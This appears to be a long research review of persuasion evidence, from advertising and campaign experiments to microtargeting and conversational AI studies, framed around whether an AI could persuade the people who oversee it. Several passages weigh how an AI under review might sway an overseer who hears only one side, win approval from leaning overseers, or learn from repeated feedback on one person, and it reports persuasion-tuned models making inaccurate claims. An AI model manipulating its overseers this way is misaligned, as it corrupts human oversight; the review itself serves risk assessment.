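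Suppose customers spend $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $70, and an advertisement raises that average by 35 cents. A company would need roughly 600,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the company needed a gain of 28 cents to break even on the advertisement, distinguishing 35 cents from 28 would take about 25 times as many people, because the difference is a fifth as large and the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

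Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied television advertising for 288 consumer brands in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021). They compared neighbouring areas in different television markets, which saw different amounts of advertising, but did not randomize anything. For a typical brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by only about 0.1%. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money.

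These studies mostly concern reminders about familiar products, so they reveal little about how much a determined persuader could influence someone. They do show that companies can spend heavily on persuasion for years without knowing whether it works. This weakens the argument that advertisers would have found a powerful technique if one existed, because a company that cannot measure its results will struggle to find better techniques.

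### Where effects are larger

Campaign contact has larger effects when voters have no party label to guide them. Across the ballot measure campaigns that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in both kinds of election as clear, which seems too strong for primaries taken as a group.

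Longer conversations have produced some of the most durable effects. In deep canvassing, the canvasser listens without judging, asks about the voter's own experiences and exchanges personal stories. Broockman and Kalla tested it in a randomized experiment with 501 voters in Florida, reported in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later.

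*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports later deep canvassing experiments with 6,869 voters. In one, on attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants, arguments alone had no effect, but conversations that also included an exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The reduction was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 53rd percentile. A short conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, but this one was no larger than many effects that people call minimal.

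Studies of media exposure look at much longer contact. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns where cable companies introduced the conservative channel earlier with towns where they introduced it later. Its arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Because only some residents watched, this implied that the channel had persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers who were not already Republican voters, depending on the measure of viewership. Months of viewing may persuade a substantial minority, but the uncertainty is large and cable companies did not choose the towns at random.

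Experiments on social media have found smaller effects. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2024) had people deactivate their accounts before the election and found that the main effect was less political participation, mostly online. Other studies from the same project, listed in Tech Policy Press's *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, found that reshared posts did not detectably affect opinions.

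### Why the effects are small

Inattention probably accounts for much of the weakness of leaflets and online advertisements, but it can't fully explain the small effects of campaign persuasion. Canvassers spoke to voters face to face, and over 90% of the people Coppock, Hill and Vavreck assigned to watch a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one.

Opposing messages also limit what a campaign message can do, because by the end of a campaign everyone has already heard both sides. Another message adds little, and anything it briefly brings to mind soon competes with everything else the voter has heard. In an individually randomized experiment, the other side can't cancel the effect by replying only to the treatment group, because it doesn't know who is in it.

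Party loyalty is harder to assess because voters might reject information that favours the other party, or they might accept it but already know so much that one more fact makes little difference. Broockman and Kalla (2023) tried to separate these possibilities in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, using four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 election. Voters knew much less about Biden than about Trump, who had been in the news every day for four years. Messages about Biden should therefore have worked better if prior knowledge was the obstacle, while messages about either man should have failed if loyalty made people reject information.

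In the podcast episode *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, Kalla told Matt Grossmann (2022) that messages for or against Biden moved the gap between the candidates by about four points, compared with one and a half for messages about Trump. Specific claims worked better than vague ones, and even strong Republicans moved towards Biden after reading favourable information about him. Kalla warned against expecting effects of the same size in a real campaign, because participants answered immediately after reading. The comparison between the two candidates is therefore more informative than either number.

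Another survey experiment counts against the idea that partisans simply resist persuasion. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. It found that people were no less open to an argument when their own party's leader took the opposite position.

If prior knowledge is the main obstacle to persuasion, we can infer little from the near-zero result for general elections about people judging something unfamiliar. An overseer checking an AI's work often has no party label to go by and no strong opinion about the answer, and may hear only one side. Overseers also give their verdict before any effect can fade. They are more like voters reading about an obscure ballot measure, and campaigns on such measures have persuaded a few people in every hundred.

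### How much searching campaigns do

Campaigns increasingly test their messages before using them. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed every test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 participants. Because it is complete, nobody could have left out advertisements that failed to persuade.

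The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races. In 2020, the average effect was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in the others. These are immediate effects in survey experiments, and the researchers expect much smaller ones in the field. Some advertisements worked considerably better than others, with a standard deviation across advertisements of roughly half the average effect. Popular theories about tone, emotion or the choice of speaker did little to predict which advertisements worked better, and what worked in 2018 often did not work in 2020. The researchers' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend over 10% of its media budget on testing.

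This kind of testing is a limited form of search. In the 2020 presidential race, the standard deviation of effects across advertisements was 0.3 percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve and a campaign could perfectly identify the best of 20 advertisements, that advertisement's expected effect would be about 1.4 points, compared with an average of 0.8. The best of 1,000 would have an expected effect of about 1.8 points, so choosing among more advertisements of the same kind adds little. The calculation does not apply to messages unlike any that the campaigns wrote, or to a process that uses each result to design the next attempt.

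It also concerns the best single advertisement for a whole audience. The message that works best on one person could be quite different, and might have no effect on most other people. Researchers have studied tailored messages separately, but the campaigns described here sent the same few messages to thousands or millions of people. Working America's canvassers came closest to individual persuasion because they asked each voter which issue mattered most, but they followed a script and usually had one short conversation. When it failed, they went on to the next house instead of coming back with a better argument.

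## Experiments on tailoring messages to the individual

Tailoring means choosing or writing a message to fit what the sender knows about the recipient. It matters here because a message with a small average effect could have a large effect on the people it suits. Suppose half of all voters are extraverts and half are introverts. One advertisement wins over 10% of extraverts and no introverts, and another does the reverse. Showing either one to everybody raises support by 5 percentage points, while showing each voter the one that suits them raises it by 10.

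The gain from tailoring depends on how much people's responses differ. If extraverts and introverts reacted alike to both advertisements, matching would achieve nothing. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that broad groups of voters react similarly to campaign advertisements, so tailoring by party or region may add little. Responses might differ more by personality, or by something more individual.

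### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook advertising

Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made the idea of tailoring messages to individuals famous. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed that it had inferred voters' personalities from their online behaviour and exploited their psychological weaknesses. The firm closed in 2018, after investigations had opened in several countries. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) conclude that its claims were most likely exaggerated. They accept that software can infer personality, and cite a study in which software judged people's personalities more accurately from 300 Facebook Likes than their spouses did. But a sender who knows someone's personality may still not know what would persuade them.

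Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested ads tailored to personality in three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so they used Likes as a stand-in. For instance, people who liked the TV series *Stargate* tended to be introverted.

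The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, with some advertisements written for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 54% more likely to buy something. Matching raised purchases from 9.8 to 15.1 per 100,000 women reached, or one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 women. Matching did not change the number who clicked.

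The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched advertisements to openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Matching raised the installation rate from 0.51% to 0.66%, mostly because of its effect on people low in openness. The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience the researchers had found to be introverted. An advertisement about winding down after a hard day had an installation rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual one about intense action.

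Even so, matching roughly halved the beauty retailer's cost per sale from its extraverted advertisements, from £15.93 to £8.32. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the research showed psychological targeting was effective for "digital mass persuasion". That is a fair description for an advertiser, but the effect is far weaker than control over any particular customer.

Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's delivery system could have biased the comparison. Its software tries to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond, not to a random part of the chosen audience, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where one advertisement reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926.

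*Reply to Eckles et al* agrees that such algorithms can threaten field studies, but considers them unlikely to explain this pattern of results. This is reasonable, because in the first two campaigns each advertisement did better with the audience it was meant for, and a bias that simply favoured one advertisement would not produce that pattern. But the software might have been better at finding buyers when the advertisement suited the audience, which would exaggerate a real effect, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

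### Matching tested advertisements to voters

Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control who sees what. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, reports a large one, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or read basic information about the policy. The two policies were universal basic income and the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, a proposed immigration law.

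The researchers used those responses to train a statistical model that predicted which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. They then tested it with more than 5,000 new participants. Some saw the advertisement the model predicted would work best on them, while others saw the one that had done best overall, a random one, or only the basic information.

Choosing the advertisement by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. For example, if the best single advertisement moved opinion by 3 percentage points, a 70% improvement would raise that to 5.1 points. The benefit varied between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common campaign situation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even random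 advertisements moved opinion on basic income, whereas opinion on immigration shifted clearly only with targeting.

Targeting by up to four traits worked no better than targeting by one. The extra traits may have contained no useful information, or the model may have had too little data to learn from them. If 23,000 people were split evenly across 20 advertisements and every combination of four yes-or-no traits, each group would have about 70 people, far too few to detect an effect of a few points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting often helps but is "clearly not mind control".

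### Messages written by language models

A language model can write a new message for every reader, so persuaders no longer need a stock of ready-made advertisements. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that personalised persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier". Most of the early experiments did not find so large an effect.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 200-word arguments on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some participants read an argument written for a general audience. Others read one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. A third group read arguments tailored to false details, and a control group read nothing. The table gives each effect relative to the control group, in percentage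 points.

| Issue | General argument | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored arguments did not differ significantly from either of the other kinds. On China and NATO, they did significantly worse than the general argument. Each additional fact about the reader added an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was also not a significant effect.

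Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 had a poor idea of what particular groups believe and wrote for stereotypes. The second explanation would also explain why Tappin's result differed, because Tappin's team had measured how different kinds of people responded to each advertisement, while GPT-4 had to guess. The messages date from July 2023, so a current model might guess much better.

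Simchon and colleagues asked about 2,850 British participants, across four studies, to rate the persuasiveness of political advertisements. People gave higher ratings to advertisements that suited their level of openness. The effect was less than half as large when ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit different readers, and with the older GPT-3 it was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that matching advertisements to readers mattered far less in these data than differences between advertisements or between people.

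Simchon and colleagues estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded when that person's rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale. Such ratings correlate with attitudes, but someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. The advantage seems to persist despite disclosure, since pop-up warnings did not remove it in the experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

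*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports results that look more impressive. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant in the expected direction. Most of the studies compared messages written for different personalities or moral outlooks. The last compared personalised advertisements with generic ones among 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew from earlier studies. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement based on their most extreme trait.

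People who first saw a personalised message said they would pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant. Nobody had to pay the amount they named in either case. A trip is easier to personalise than a pair of shoes, because the same city can offer nightlife to one reader and ancient history to another.

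### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored arguments did no better than a general one. If they had compared tailored arguments only with wrongly tailored ones, they would have estimated an advantage of 55%, almost the same as the 54% in the beauty campaign. A badly matched message can put people off, so beating it doesn't show that tailoring improves on a good general message. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their 2024 comparisons cannot separate the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one.

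The effect also depends on which outcome a study measures. Ratings of a message shift more easily than stated willingness to pay, and both shift more easily than actual purchases or settled political opinions.

More data about a person does not help if the model writing the message can't use it well. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person, so they went back to using a single trait.

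Personal data might be more useful in a conversation, because the persuader can see how the person responds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic demographic facts about the person they were debating. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents when it had those facts, but not clearly so when it lacked them. This suggests that the data helped, but a clear result in one condition and an unclear one in the other is weak evidence that the conditions differ.

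Other studies of conversation found weaker support for tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but no evidence that tailoring or conversation persuaded people more than a single generic message. *The levers of political persuasion* (2025), a much larger study of AI conversations, found only a small benefit from personalisation.

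### Personalisation over several days

People increasingly use AI systems that remember them, so experiments with a single conversation may underestimate the effects of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the person, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had summaries of their previous conversations.

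Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect on most outcomes. They felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent, whichever version they had. At the end, the researchers tested over-reliance by having the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object, some impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

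On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon puts people off, but that can't fully explain the result, because the memory version had nothing to remember yet. It differed from the control version only in its instructions, which the researchers acknowledge may be responsible. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey data.

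Memory may also lead people to tell a chatbot more about themselves. Participants disclosed more personal information as the days went on, and the increase was steepest in the memory group. An adversary could use this information, but this chatbot gave advice and was not set up to instil a particular belief. The study is therefore better evidence about trust and reliance than about how far personalised text can change someone's mind.

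### Traits and track records

Most of these experiments tailored messages to a few traits, such as party, age or extraversion. Two people with the same profile may respond to different arguments, and an experiment that gives each of them one message can't detect this difference. Richer profiles are now easy to obtain. Velez and colleagues asked existing AI users for a document about their preferences, written by the model they usually used. The purpose was to make the study's chatbot familiar to use, and the researchers did not test whether the documents made it more persuasive.

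A record of what has already worked on a person could be much more useful than a list of their traits. None of these experiments spent dozens of rounds trying arguments on the same person and using each result to design the next attempt. Rand notes that Facebook can keep improving its targeting for products because it learns who bought them. An AI system that trains on one overseer's ratings would likewise get feedback on every answer.

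## Survey experiments in which people talk with a persuasive AI

Unlike an advertisement, a persuader in a conversation can respond to what the person has just said. Language models have made such conversations cheap enough to test on tens of thousands of people. The conversations have much larger immediate effects than most campaign messages, and larger effects than the first AI-written messages. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) describes experiments in which single messages by OpenAI's GPT-3 moved readers by a few points on a 0–100 scale, about as far as messages by people did.

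### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers recruit paid participants online. Each participant rates a statement, usually from 0 to 100, and then has a text conversation with an AI model. In the treatment group, researchers instruct the model to argue for one side. In the control group, the model chats about something unrelated, such as recycling, to account for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, usually adjusted for each person's first rating.

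Many of the papers report these effects in percentage points, but the effects are points on the rating scale. An effect of 10 means average agreement rose by a tenth of the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides. Below, "points" means points on the scale, and "percentage points" refers to shares of people.

### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the experiments that drew most attention to the method. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, and participants rated how strongly they believed it. In the treatment group, the model then received the participant's reasons and rating and tried to talk them out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds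 and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Afterwards, 27.4% of the treatment group rated their theory as more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded ten days or two months later. A second study found an effect of 12.3 points. In both studies combined, belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

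These original figures have since needed correction. In 2026 the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. *Science*, which published the paper, issued a warning, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The summary accompanying Costello and colleagues' corrected data still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

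The facts supported the AI's position here, and many participants had probably never argued with anyone who could answer their particular evidence. Special trust in machines does not seem to explain the result, because *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is human.

### What makes a model more persuasive

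Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied which features of a model affect how persuasive it is. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 it had 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear benefit from interaction, but its sample was much smaller.

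Larger models persuaded more, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, and raised a small one from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily. The procedure is a mild form of search for persuasive text, and its effects were small. But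 it could only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway, and the second model was trained on conversations with thousands of different people, not on repeated attempts to persuade one person.

Giving the model information about the participant increased the effect by only 0.4 points. The model's instructions made more difference. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to use deep canvassing, which has worked for human canvassers, was less effective than just telling it to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between the conditions.

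The most persuasive setups were also less accurate. Automated checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, the figure was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones.

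Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. The estimated shifts are large for a short conversation, but they are still averages.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) used the design during real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model was instructed to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise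 psychedelic drugs.

In all three national elections, Lin and colleagues found that conversations with an AI changed candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* adds that the models were particularly persuasive with the other candidate's supporters, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. This fits evidence from campaign experiments that partisans respond to information they have not heard before.

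Instructions to be truthful did not guarantee accuracy. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai warn that a model may contain more information about some subjects than others and so spread inaccuracies unevenly.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than a skilled person would in the same conversation, which the findings above don't establish. The study included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, software matched each participant with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The two then discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes.

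The researchers gave the humans a good chance to compete with the AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. Another group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people in a persuasion tournament. The table shows each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group, in points.

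| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

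During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. (The last figure in the table comes from comparing each group only with the AI in its own study. By that method, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.) None of the 275 people in the debater, tournament and public groups had an estimated persuasive effect higher than the AI's average.

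The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before sending them. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims correlated closely with the size of the persuasive effect.

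This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, though the experiment changed length and speed together and so can't separate their effects. It also suggests that the format favored AI. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, much slower than speech, and could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. They might do better aloud, and salespeople or negotiators might do better than debaters.

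Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal and talked with the AI, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the different groups of humans. The 48% figure doesn't show that AI can convert half of its opponents at will, because someone who starts just below the middle of the scale can cross it with a small move, and the figure includes anyone who would have crossed after a neutral chat. The 16.5-percentage-point gap between AI and humans is a better measure of what AI added.

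In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but donors who talked with the AI also gave more.

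### Opinions and actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

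The researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model mix all the techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

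These correlations compare conditions rather than people, and with so few conditions they could easily miss a moderate relationship. But a further analysis offers a plausible explanation. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Much of the effect on signing therefore came from getting supporters to act. Giving approval is also an act, so an AI might get it from an overseer already leaning towards "yes" without changing their opinion much.

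### Comparing models with campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, conversations raised the share who supported cheaper, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, conversations moved a net 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement in an earlier study. That study used an older model and found no difference between AI and advertisements. The comparison gives the chatbots an advantage because they typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, which took much more of the participant's time than a short video.

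In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. The averages across issues are imprecise, but Claude models came first in both experiments and Grok 4 usually came last.

Results from the benchmark cast some doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts. Chen and colleagues borrowed the instruction to supply facts that had worked best in the British experiments. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. When another model rated the strategies used in the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change, while suggesting concrete actions had the strongest. The suggestions may not have caused the change, though, since a chatbot may suggest calling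 a representative only once the person has started to agree. Even so, the evidence that information is the main mechanism comes largely from British policy debates, and the finding may not hold for every model or goal.

### Paid attention, expected answers and missing opponents

Researchers pay people to have these conversations, and most people would probably ignore a chatbot that brought up electoral reform. In the experiments on 707 issues, participants could stop after two turns without losing their pay but averaged seven, so many found the conversation interesting enough to continue. That is little evidence of how many would have started it without pay. This is a serious problem for predictions about elections, but it matters less for oversight, because developers also pay overseers to read what an AI writes.

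Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. According to Nature Asia (2025), those in the three-country election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Measuring donations and signatures gives some protection against this because participants have to give something up, but in these experiments they gave up only an email address or, at most, a few pounds of bonus money.

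Lasting effects are better evidence that people changed their minds. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. People seem to have little reason to keep trying to please the researchers after so long, so some of them probably did change their minds. But the follow-up cannot establish how much of the original 12.9 points was sincere, because forgetting and initial politeness would both produce a decline.

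This objection applies less to AI's lead over humans than to the total effect. The AI and human persuaders argued for the same side, and participants did not know which they were talking to. The AI's longer messages might have made the desired answer more obvious, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole lead.

The lack of an opposing speaker is harder to assess, because none of these experiments had a second AI argue the other side in the same conversation. Two results suggest that opposition would reduce an AI's influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that later corrections could undo the conspiracy beliefs a model had created. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to convince people of economists' consensus views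 when they thought it was politically biased. A real opponent would be quick to accuse it of bias. In a campaign, both sides could also use AI, and their effects might largely cancel. An overseer who hears only from the AI under review has no opposing speaker to offset its influence.

### How far more information could go

These experiments are strong evidence that AI is superhuman at persuasion in the sense that it is better on average than the best human persuaders tested, at least in text. But the likely mechanism, delivering a lot of relevant information quickly, does not seem likely to lead to near-total control. In the contest with the debaters, effects rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling, such as from 12 claims to 37, went with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, 111 claims would add another 4 points and 333 claims another 4, but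 few people would read that many claims.

Text that people could not resist would have to work in some other way, and nobody in these experiments was looking for it. The result for the slowed-down AI gives some support to the suggestion in *AI safety via debate* that statements to a human judge should be short. But shorter, slower messages only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of coached debaters, who still moved people by almost 10 points.

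## A field experiment on covert persuasion by a chatbot in everyday use

In survey experiments, researchers arrange the persuasive conversation, but in ordinary life someone has to start it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asked why models that outperform expert human persuaders in studies had so little visible effect outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that turning this ability into real influence may be hard. The lack of visible cases is weak evidence that AI has little influence, because successful covert persuasion would be difficult to see. A week after Tadepalli's essay, Velez and colleagues published an experiment that measured covert persuasion directly.

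### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. If a chatbot talks with 1% of the population and persuades 10% of those people, it persuades 0.1% of the population.

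Survey experiments measure how much a conversation persuades people, but not what it costs to get them to have one, so Chen and colleagues also estimated that cost. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. In their survey experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If the effect were the same for people who clicked on the advertisements, each persuaded voter would cost $74. Recruiting from a paid survey panel lowered that to $48, but the panel had only about 110,000 active American members, enough to persuade about 5,500 voters.

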